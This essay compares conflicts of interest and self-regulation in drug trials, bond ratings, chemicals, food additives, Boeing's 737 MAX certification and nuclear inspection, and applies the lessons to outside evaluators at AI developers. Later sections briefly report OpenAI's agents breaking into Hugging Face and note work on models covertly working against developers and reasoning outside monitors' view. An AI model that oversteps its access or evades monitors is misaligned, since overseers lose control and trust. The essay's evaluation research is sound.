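Sponsored trials still tend to favour the sponsor's product. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials paid for entirely by industry did so, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably raised by the choice of highly cited trials, since doctors probably cite successful treatments more often than failures. But *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* found no link between sponsorship and the measured benefit of online treatment for insomnia, though with about 28 trials it could have detected only a fairly strong one.

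### Bond ratings

In 1970, the rating agency Moody's began charging borrowers instead of investors for its credit ratings. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment arrangements.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging borrowers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. This saved a borrower about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

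A general change in the bond market cannot easily explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. The rise also appeared only where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues identified by the higher fees S&P could expect or the borrower's lower credit quality.

The main rival explanation is that S&P had learned more about the borrowers, since a borrower that hires an agency may show it confidential plans and accounts. *The impact of issuer pay on corporate bond rating properties* found that the more optimistic ratings of borrower-paid agencies predicted higher profits later. After the switch, those agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than investor-paid ones. Both explanations may be right, and they are hard to separate because private information is probably most useful for weaker borrowers, who also have the most to gain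 from a lenient grade. Similarly, an evaluator that works for an AI developer gets better access but also has a reason to please the developer.

The sums at stake grew in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks packaged loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that if an agency refused a bank the top grade, the bank would go to a more compliant one. The agencies were penalized years later, but never severely enough to threaten their survival. Banks could shop around even with few agencies to choose from. Three agencies still do at least 95% of the world's corporate bond rating business, according to Penn State.

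A study summarised by the journal Review of Finance found that rating agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to the types of bond that earned them the most. In 2005 structured finance, the category that includes packaged loans, brought in 2.5 times as much revenue as corporate bonds. Honest mistakes could explain some of this pattern. The products were new, and analysts who shared a wrong assumption about house prices would all have erred in the same direction.

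Returning to investor-paid ratings would not clearly solve the problem. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, by Qin and Zhou, compares three borrower-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors can also want a particular rating, since those who already own a bond benefit from a good one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters lean towards what their investor clients want, although a more sophisticated group of investors reduces the bias.

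The borrower-paid agencies that performed well faced an outside check that no contract could remove, because anyone could see whether a bond defaulted and compare that with its rating.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to AI developers' safety frameworks, because the companies wrote the rules themselves. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's leading US trade body, created it in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people earlier that decade, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

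All members had to adopt the programme's six codes, with more than 100 practices. Under the codes, companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each chose its own target. Each company also assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any members for poor compliance.

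King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used federal records for 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members of the programme started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies had joined or left during the period. They therefore advised caution about calling the programme harmful, but were more confident that it had not sped up members' progress. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to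 improve faster, while members continued at about the same pace.

Companies reported their own emissions, so members may have looked dirtier partly because they counted more carefully. Companies with the worst problems may also have been the most likely to join.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for the second possibility. They predicted whether a plant's owner would join by using facts that should not affect that plant's own pollution, such as the characteristics of the owner's other plants. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a similar plant outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so the increase would offset between three and four years of that decline.

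That figure depends heavily on the statistical correction. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, noted that members' air pollution relative to the size of their workforce fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members. These raw numbers made the programme look successful, but in the draft's main results membership made no difference on average, and only some versions of the analysis showed an increase in pollution, of 7% to 9%. The evidence that Responsible Care did not clearly reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of harm.

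The programme seems to have done much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

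The association had no penalties for either accidents or pollution, so the lack of penalties cannot explain the different results. A plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its staff and exposes it to lawsuits, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the company. If so, AI developers' own safety work should be more reliable for failures that hurt the company or its customers than for those that harm strangers.

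Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warned against relying on programmes like Responsible Care that lacked outside certification. The industry had already begun to add outside checks. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory in 2005.

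*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. A certifier can confirm that a company has a sound management system without measuring its emissions. Outside audits of whether an AI developer followed its own framework could have the same weakness.

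Li and Khanna's *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018) found that membership led to fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. This may have been reasonable if inspectors cared mostly about accidents, but it also meant less outside scrutiny of pollution from companies that had not shown they were cleaner than non-members.

Researchers still disagree about whether voluntary environmental programmes in general reduce pollution. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) mentions an early study that credited the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme with significant reductions, and a later one that found the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe both sides as arguing with equal conviction. Even if the favourable study is right, 33/50 is a poor guide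 to self-regulation without sanctions, because the agency that ran it also enforced pollution law.

### Food additives

American food makers can go further than chemical companies did and decide for themselves that a product may go on sale. A new food additive normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A substance that is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) does not, and its maker can decide that it qualifies. When Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined this practice in 2013, the maker did not have to tell the FDA.

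Neltner and colleagues examined 451 decisions about the safety of food additives from 1997 to 2012. A manufacturer's employee made 22% of them, according to *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013), published by Pew Charitable Trusts, where some of the researchers worked. Food Safety Magazine's *Study Finds Widespread Conflicts of Interest in Food-Safety Decisions* (2013) puts the share at more than 35% when consultants chosen by the manufacturers are included. Natural Products Insider adds that no manufacturer that notified the FDA had used a standing panel selected by a third party, the arrangement Neltner and colleagues considered least likely to involve a conflict of interest.

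These figures show who made the decisions, but not whether the decisions were wrong. The researchers accepted that conflicts of interest do not necessarily make experts biased. They also had no independently judged additives for comparison, so they could not measure the size of any effect. NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* quotes a critic who defended a toxicologist who had served on many panels, arguing that the researchers should have been pleased to see someone with such expertise involved. This is a fair point in fields with few qualified people, including AI evaluation, but it does not explain why the manufacturer has to choose the experts.

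The decisions that outsiders cannot see are a bigger problem. Manufacturers had declared about 1,000 additives safe without informing the FDA, according to *GRAS is crass* (Labs, 2013). In 2010, the Government Accountability Office had found the agency's oversight inadequate. Companies that notified the FDA may have been more careful than those that did not, so the 451 decisions may make the system look better than it was. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) reported that the conflicts of interest persisted ten years later.

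### How far the findings apply to AI

In the drug and bond studies, the bias was larger where more money was at stake. Oostrom found a bigger sponsorship effect for novel drugs and for drugs with larger sales, although strong published results may have raised those sales. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater. Major AI releases are both novel and valuable, so developers probably lean somewhat towards release when they judge their safety.

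Outside checkers helped most when someone could penalize the company. Medical journals could refuse to publish a trial, whereas the Responsible Care certifiers produced no measurable improvement. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need explicit penalties administered by "informed outsiders", and pointed to nuclear power, where a government regulator backed up the industry's own inspectors.

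The sizes of these effects do not transfer to AI, because the researchers had three advantages that people studying AI safety lack. The first is that the products they studied stayed the same. Paroxetine is the same molecule whoever pays for the trial, but AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

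They also had agreed measures of success or harm, such as a depression score, a weight of toxic chemicals or a missed bond payment. AI developers and evaluators have no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is. One reader of Scholl's article added that rating agencies could at least examine all the loan records, while an AI auditor can inspect only part of what happens inside a model.

Finally, these comparisons had many cases. Suppose independent evaluators found 60% of AI models safe, while evaluators paid by developers were as biased as the sponsored studies in Cochrane's review and therefore found 76% safe. Researchers would need about 125 verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments are far too few. The most serious harms may never provide enough cases, because safety work aims to prevent even one.

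The AI industry could have better records without waiting for disasters. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions every year. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Without such a record for AI, outsiders depend on what each company chooses to disclose.

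## Case histories: Boeing's delegated certification and nuclear power's peer inspections

Statistics can show that companies' own checks tend to favour them, but reveal little about what happens inside a company when someone notices a problem. Two American cases provide some of that detail. Boeing's employees certified much of the 737 MAX airliner on the government's behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months. The operators of nuclear power plants set up their own inspection organisation after an accident in 1979, and many people credit it with making the plants safer.

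### How Boeing came to act for its regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an American aircraft design before airlines can use it. The law lets the agency delegate much of this work to qualified people outside government, including the manufacturers' own employees. It has done so for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. Under a programme that began in 2005, the FAA delegates the work to a company, which runs a unit of staff who represent the agency. Boeing chose, employed and paid the members of its unit, but they had to act for the FAA when they did this work.

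On paper, FAA certification is stricter than anything in AI. The FAA writes the standard, the manufacturer must show that its design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. The agency intended to delegate only low-risk or well-understood work and to have its own engineers review new or safety-critical features.

The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the agency approved the aircraft, Boeing held 79 of 91.

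### How dangerous software came to look like a minor change

The MAX's engines were larger than those on the previous 737 and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading from one sensor could set it off.

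Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present the MAX as little changed. It was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and airlines could save money if pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it thought pilots could finish in about two hours.

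The committee's documents show what people inside Boeing knew during these years:

- In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In June 2013, staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes warned that calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.
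- In December 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS misbehave.
- In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's tail surface further at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts failed.
- In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about false sensor readings. Colleagues discounted them.

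Safety engineers judge a malfunction partly by what the crew can do about it. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a false activation of MCAS, although its hazard assessments said that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. It also never analysed the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other, because it considered that combination extremely improbable. Boeing therefore did not class MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn closer scrutiny from the FAA.

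Boeing's insiders had identified the main weaknesses more than a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, except for the one found in the flight test, which they knew about at least several months before. This supports the argument that people close to a system are best placed to find its faults. But although at least four representatives knew about the ten-second result, none seems to have told the FAA, and the rules did not require Boeing to share it. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

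Senior people at Boeing also lacked information. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He said he had relied on his engineers.

### What the regulator knew

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS in meetings in 2012 and 2013 but emphasized the engines and other changes, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) report on a timeline by the US Transportation Department's inspector general. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing did not submit certification documents on later changes to MCAS, including the increase in the software's power to lower the nose.

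According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in test flights had heard that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but the engineers who certified the aircraft and the people who approved pilot training had not. Within hours of Boeing's managers approving the redesign, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

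An international panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). AVweb's *Review Panel* adds that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The work had been divided among many people, and each person's part looked acceptable.

The FAA also had trouble resisting Boeing when it did have the facts. The House committee describes managers overruling the agency's own experts on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. In a 2020 draft survey, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service said outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this affected safety.

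### Two crashes

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before, and its false readings made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the system. The captain did not record that step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not have an instruction that might have saved them.

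A cockpit alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and one of the FAA's representatives at the company agreed that the repair could wait until 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the crash. Anthropic's missing biological weapons filters are a partial parallel, since in both cases a safeguard that was supposed to be in place did not work. But Anthropic did not know about its gap, whereas Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it found the fault.

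The second crash is harder to excuse. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a repair to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. Officials may have reasoned that the risk in any few months was small. In January 2019 the FAA did its own detailed analysis of MCAS for the first time, and several of its engineers told the inspector general that they had not had a complete view of the system until then, according to The Columbian. On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after MCAS activated on false readings, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

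### The defence of delegation

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and blamed gaps in the FAA's guidance and poor communication for the misunderstanding of MCAS. Two senior Republicans on the House committee had made the same point about the process a year earlier, in a statement that AJOT published. The Democratic staff replied, in effect, that a system is flawed if an aircraft that complies with it can crash twice in five months. Both views can be true, so an audit that checks only whether a company followed its procedures, as Anthropic's yearly outside review does, could miss flaws in the procedures themselves.

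The FAA also could not have done the work itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post in favour of delegation, compares the agency's roughly 400 certification engineers with Boeing's 40,000 or more. Historically, the FAA assigned fewer than 100 of its engineers directly to the company. Even a much larger agency would have depended on Boeing for most of what it knew about the aircraft.

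Aviation also had an excellent record under delegation. U.S. airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year. The House committee thinks that record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. Pilot training, maintenance and decades of experience with older designs also contributed to the record, so it doesn't measure the effect of delegation alone.

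There had been warnings, however. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations into Boeing, which it settled for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if problems continued. Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion. Also in 2015, the inspector general reported that FAA inspectors often found only minor faults in delegated work, such as paperwork errors.

### Where the delegation stands in 2026

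Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it would not activate repeatedly, and the MAX returned to service in November 2020. The next month, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency a say in who serves in the delegated units. Even so, the inspector general found in 2021 that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence. The FAA accepted all 14 of his office's recommendations, but two remain open on the inspectors general's public register. One concerns the rule for new technology in existing aircraft models, which had a gap that let MCAS through.

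The FAA had also taken back the task of certifying that each new aircraft leaving the factory matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It reserved this task for its own staff in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Officials tried to return it to Boeing in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA capped production, and Fortune (2025) reports that the agency sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations around that time.

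The FAA's next attempt at delegation was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA certified finished aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months, FAA (2026) announced that both sets of checks had produced comparable findings, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing resumed certifying all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA still inspects and audits Boeing's production.

This comparison is better evidence than most AI developers can offer for their own checks, because two checkers applied the same outside standard to the same products. AI companies could copy it by having outsiders repeat some of their tests. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the weeks, so its staff may have taken more care than usual. The check also covers only whether an aircraft matches its approved design, and the fault in MCAS was part of that design. Boeing still cannot approve the designs of the new MAX 7 and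 MAX 10 on its own.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended an industry body to raise standards, and nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The operators fund and oversee INPO. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separately sets and enforces the legal minimum.

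Teams of permanent INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators inspect each plant, so the inspectors know how a plant works and where problems tend to go unnoticed. Operators help write the performance standards, but INPO has the final say, according to a presentation from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The standards are meant to promote excellence, not only compliance with the law.

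INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, which it keeps from the public. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at a yearly conference where INPO ranks the plants from best to worst in front of the operators' chief executives. A chief executive can dismiss a regulator's complaint as bureaucracy, but will find it harder to dismiss a low ranking in front of competent peers.

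If a plant doesn't improve, INPO takes its criticism to the owner's board. CSIS lists changes of leadership and even shutdown among the possible results. In the best-known example, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987, after operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the owner's two top executives soon left.

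INPO did not have this authority from the start. CSIS notes that some members challenged it during its first five years. In response, senior executives reviewed the institute and strengthened it.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is named for the operators' motive in supporting INPO. They recognized that an accident at any one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same explanation for the industry's support.

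The operators are also tied together financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they must help pay if an accident at another company's plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A poor grade from INPO, though not made public, also raises what a member pays for insurance. Most operators at the time sold electricity in their own regions and did not compete for customers, which made it easier to tell each other about faults.

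An operator that ignored INPO also still had to satisfy the federal regulator, the NRC, which could close its plant. When a White House commission considered a similar body for the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

### How good the evidence for INPO is

Rees called the change in American nuclear safety after 1979 extraordinary, and the success of self-regulation surprising. His judgement deserves weight because he made the first detailed study. But every American operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare its members with similar operators outside it, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. Some of the improvement would probably have come without INPO, because the NRC was tightening its own rules during the same years and the 1979 accident had badly frightened the operators.

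Much of the other testimony comes from people with a stake in the institute. In a talk at CISAC, a Stanford research centre, James Ellis, who had led INPO, gave five reasons for its success, including chief executives' involvement, accountability and an exclusive focus on safety. The NRC's *The United States of America Eighth National Report* (2019), which presents American nuclear safety to other governments, lists INPO as joint author. These accounts help explain how INPO works, but they are weak evidence of how much it achieved.

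Confidentiality makes the question harder to settle. Operators are probably more candid when they know a bad report will not reach the newspapers, but outsiders cannot check whether poor grades predict accidents or whether plants improve after receiving them. Inspectors can also miss things. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The damage had grown for years despite visits from both INPO and the NRC.

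### Comparing the cases with AI

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the standard | The FAA | The NRC set a legal minimum and INPO a higher standard | Each developer, within broad legal duties |
| Who did most of the checking | Boeing staff acting for the FAA | INPO staff and people from other operators, alongside the NRC | The developer's own staff, with invited outsiders |
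| Who could stop work | Boeing and the FAA | The operator, under pressure from INPO, and the NRC | The developer's leaders and, at some companies, its board |
| Who bore the loss | Passengers, and Boeing after the crashes | The public, the operator, its insurers and the other operators | The public and the developer, with no shared fund |
| Who stood behind the self-regulator | The FAA, with too few specialists | The NRC and insurers | No American regulator that must approve a release |

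Boeing was subject to an outside standard and a regulator that could ground its aircraft, but neither was enough. The FAA depended on Boeing to tell it what mattered, and it delegated more work to the company as the project went on. In nuclear power, INPO's inspectors could examine plants themselves, and a plant's owner would lose money or standing if they found problems.

But two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because they differ in nearly every row of the table. They are also famous because of how they ended. Boeing's staff approved a great deal of work that never hurt anyone, and the House committee did not investigate other manufacturers, so the MAX case cannot show how often delegation fails. A comparable failure of judgement inside INPO would also be less likely to come to light, because INPO's reports stay private, whereas the committee collected an estimated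 600,000 pages on the MAX.

With those limits in mind, AI companies meet a few of the conditions that helped the nuclear operators. The companies are few enough that their chief executives could meet in one room. They also share some risk, since an accident at one could bring strict rules for all. Anthropic's search of its own records after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face suggests that developers can learn from a rival's problems.

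The other conditions are largely missing. No common standard binds AI developers to the same thresholds, although some of them have proposed an industry standards body. No group of inspectors has the right to enter every company, and METR's access has depended on the companies' consent. Developers also have a reason to withhold faults from their peers, because they compete directly and one company's bad grade could win customers for another. The Anthropic–OpenAI exchange showed how easily one company can end its rival's special access.

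Insurance is also a weak point. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments to settle whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies, and want public buyers to require frontier developers to carry explicit cover. An insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to inspect for it. If developers had to pay towards one another's accidents, as nuclear operators do, they would have a financial reason to care about the weakest safety programme in the industry. Small payments would not achieve this, because developers could treat them as a cost of doing business.

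Only a government can supply the remaining condition, a regulator that can stop a company when its peers fail to. Responsible Care had no such regulator to back its codes and did little to cut pollution. The MAX case suggests that the regulator would also need enough skilled staff to question what a developer tells it, and direct contact with the developer's safety staff. Boeing's representatives had asked some of the right questions. If they had been legally required to report doubts to the FAA, and protected from their managers when they did, those questions might have reached someone who could ground the aircraft.

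## Arrangements now being tried or proposed to separate checker from developer

An outsider working inside an AI developer might hear the kind of doubts that Boeing's representatives had but that never reached the FAA. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. By late November both companies had signed agreements, on quite different terms.

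### METR's team at Anthropic

Six METR staff now have Anthropic computers, space in its offices and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models (how the company designs the networks). Excluding architecture could matter because a change to it could let a model do more of its reasoning outside the text that monitors can read.

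Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than those of METR's spring reviews, when Anthropic could veto publication.

METR also takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by gifts from individuals, philanthropic foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's leaders have encouraged staff to work directly with the six experts. The arrangement comes close to the "integrated" form in IEEE's scheme. Its main weakness is that Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and could end it.

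Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see the unpublished material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Who is in it |
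|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object in public | Nobody named so far |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had reworded its CB-2 threshold, which falls in this area, three months earlier, and METR had not reviewed the equivalent section of the February report. SecureBio is therefore checking one of Anthropic's most disputed verdicts, but it needs the company's permission to publish. Because Anthropic announced the review, outsiders would at least notice if it never appeared. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards.

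The third partner is the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Its work will include red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic will pay Accenture, but it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

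Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so even if it received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, $200 million a year would be a small part of its income. By the reasoning in Bolton and colleagues' model of rating agencies, that makes it less likely than a small firm to flatter the client. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so it could lose income if its evaluators' findings put customers off Claude.

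### The dispute over publication

Anthropic did not initially offer the terms METR obtained, if the people who spoke to Reuters are right. In September, Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. But two people familiar with the negotiations said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

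The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Two remedies under discussion were to have company employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Monitoring would probably make company staff less frank with the evaluators. The ban is better justified, but it would shrink an already small supply of evaluators.

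Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publication, while it kept the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve full texts and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

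OpenAI had not followed that practice in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for a pilot review of its monitoring software. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, on computers that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had no independent right to disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected more openness in later work.

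Evaluators had meanwhile published minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The signers want independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR separately proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Both groups have an interest in stronger terms for evaluators, but most of these conditions would also benefit the public.

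### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the organisations' tasks.

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
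- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It has also provisionally agreed to test the monitors again.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for gaps.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training.

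Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which makes possible a comparison with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Questions | METR controls its methods, criteria and conclusions | Four claims that the two sides agreed |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk assessment staff | Agreed models, periods and data |
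| Contact with staff | Encouraged by Anthropic's leaders | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Money | None from AI companies | OpenAI had earlier described Apollo only as free of governance ties |
| Publication | No veto, with narrow redactions | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |

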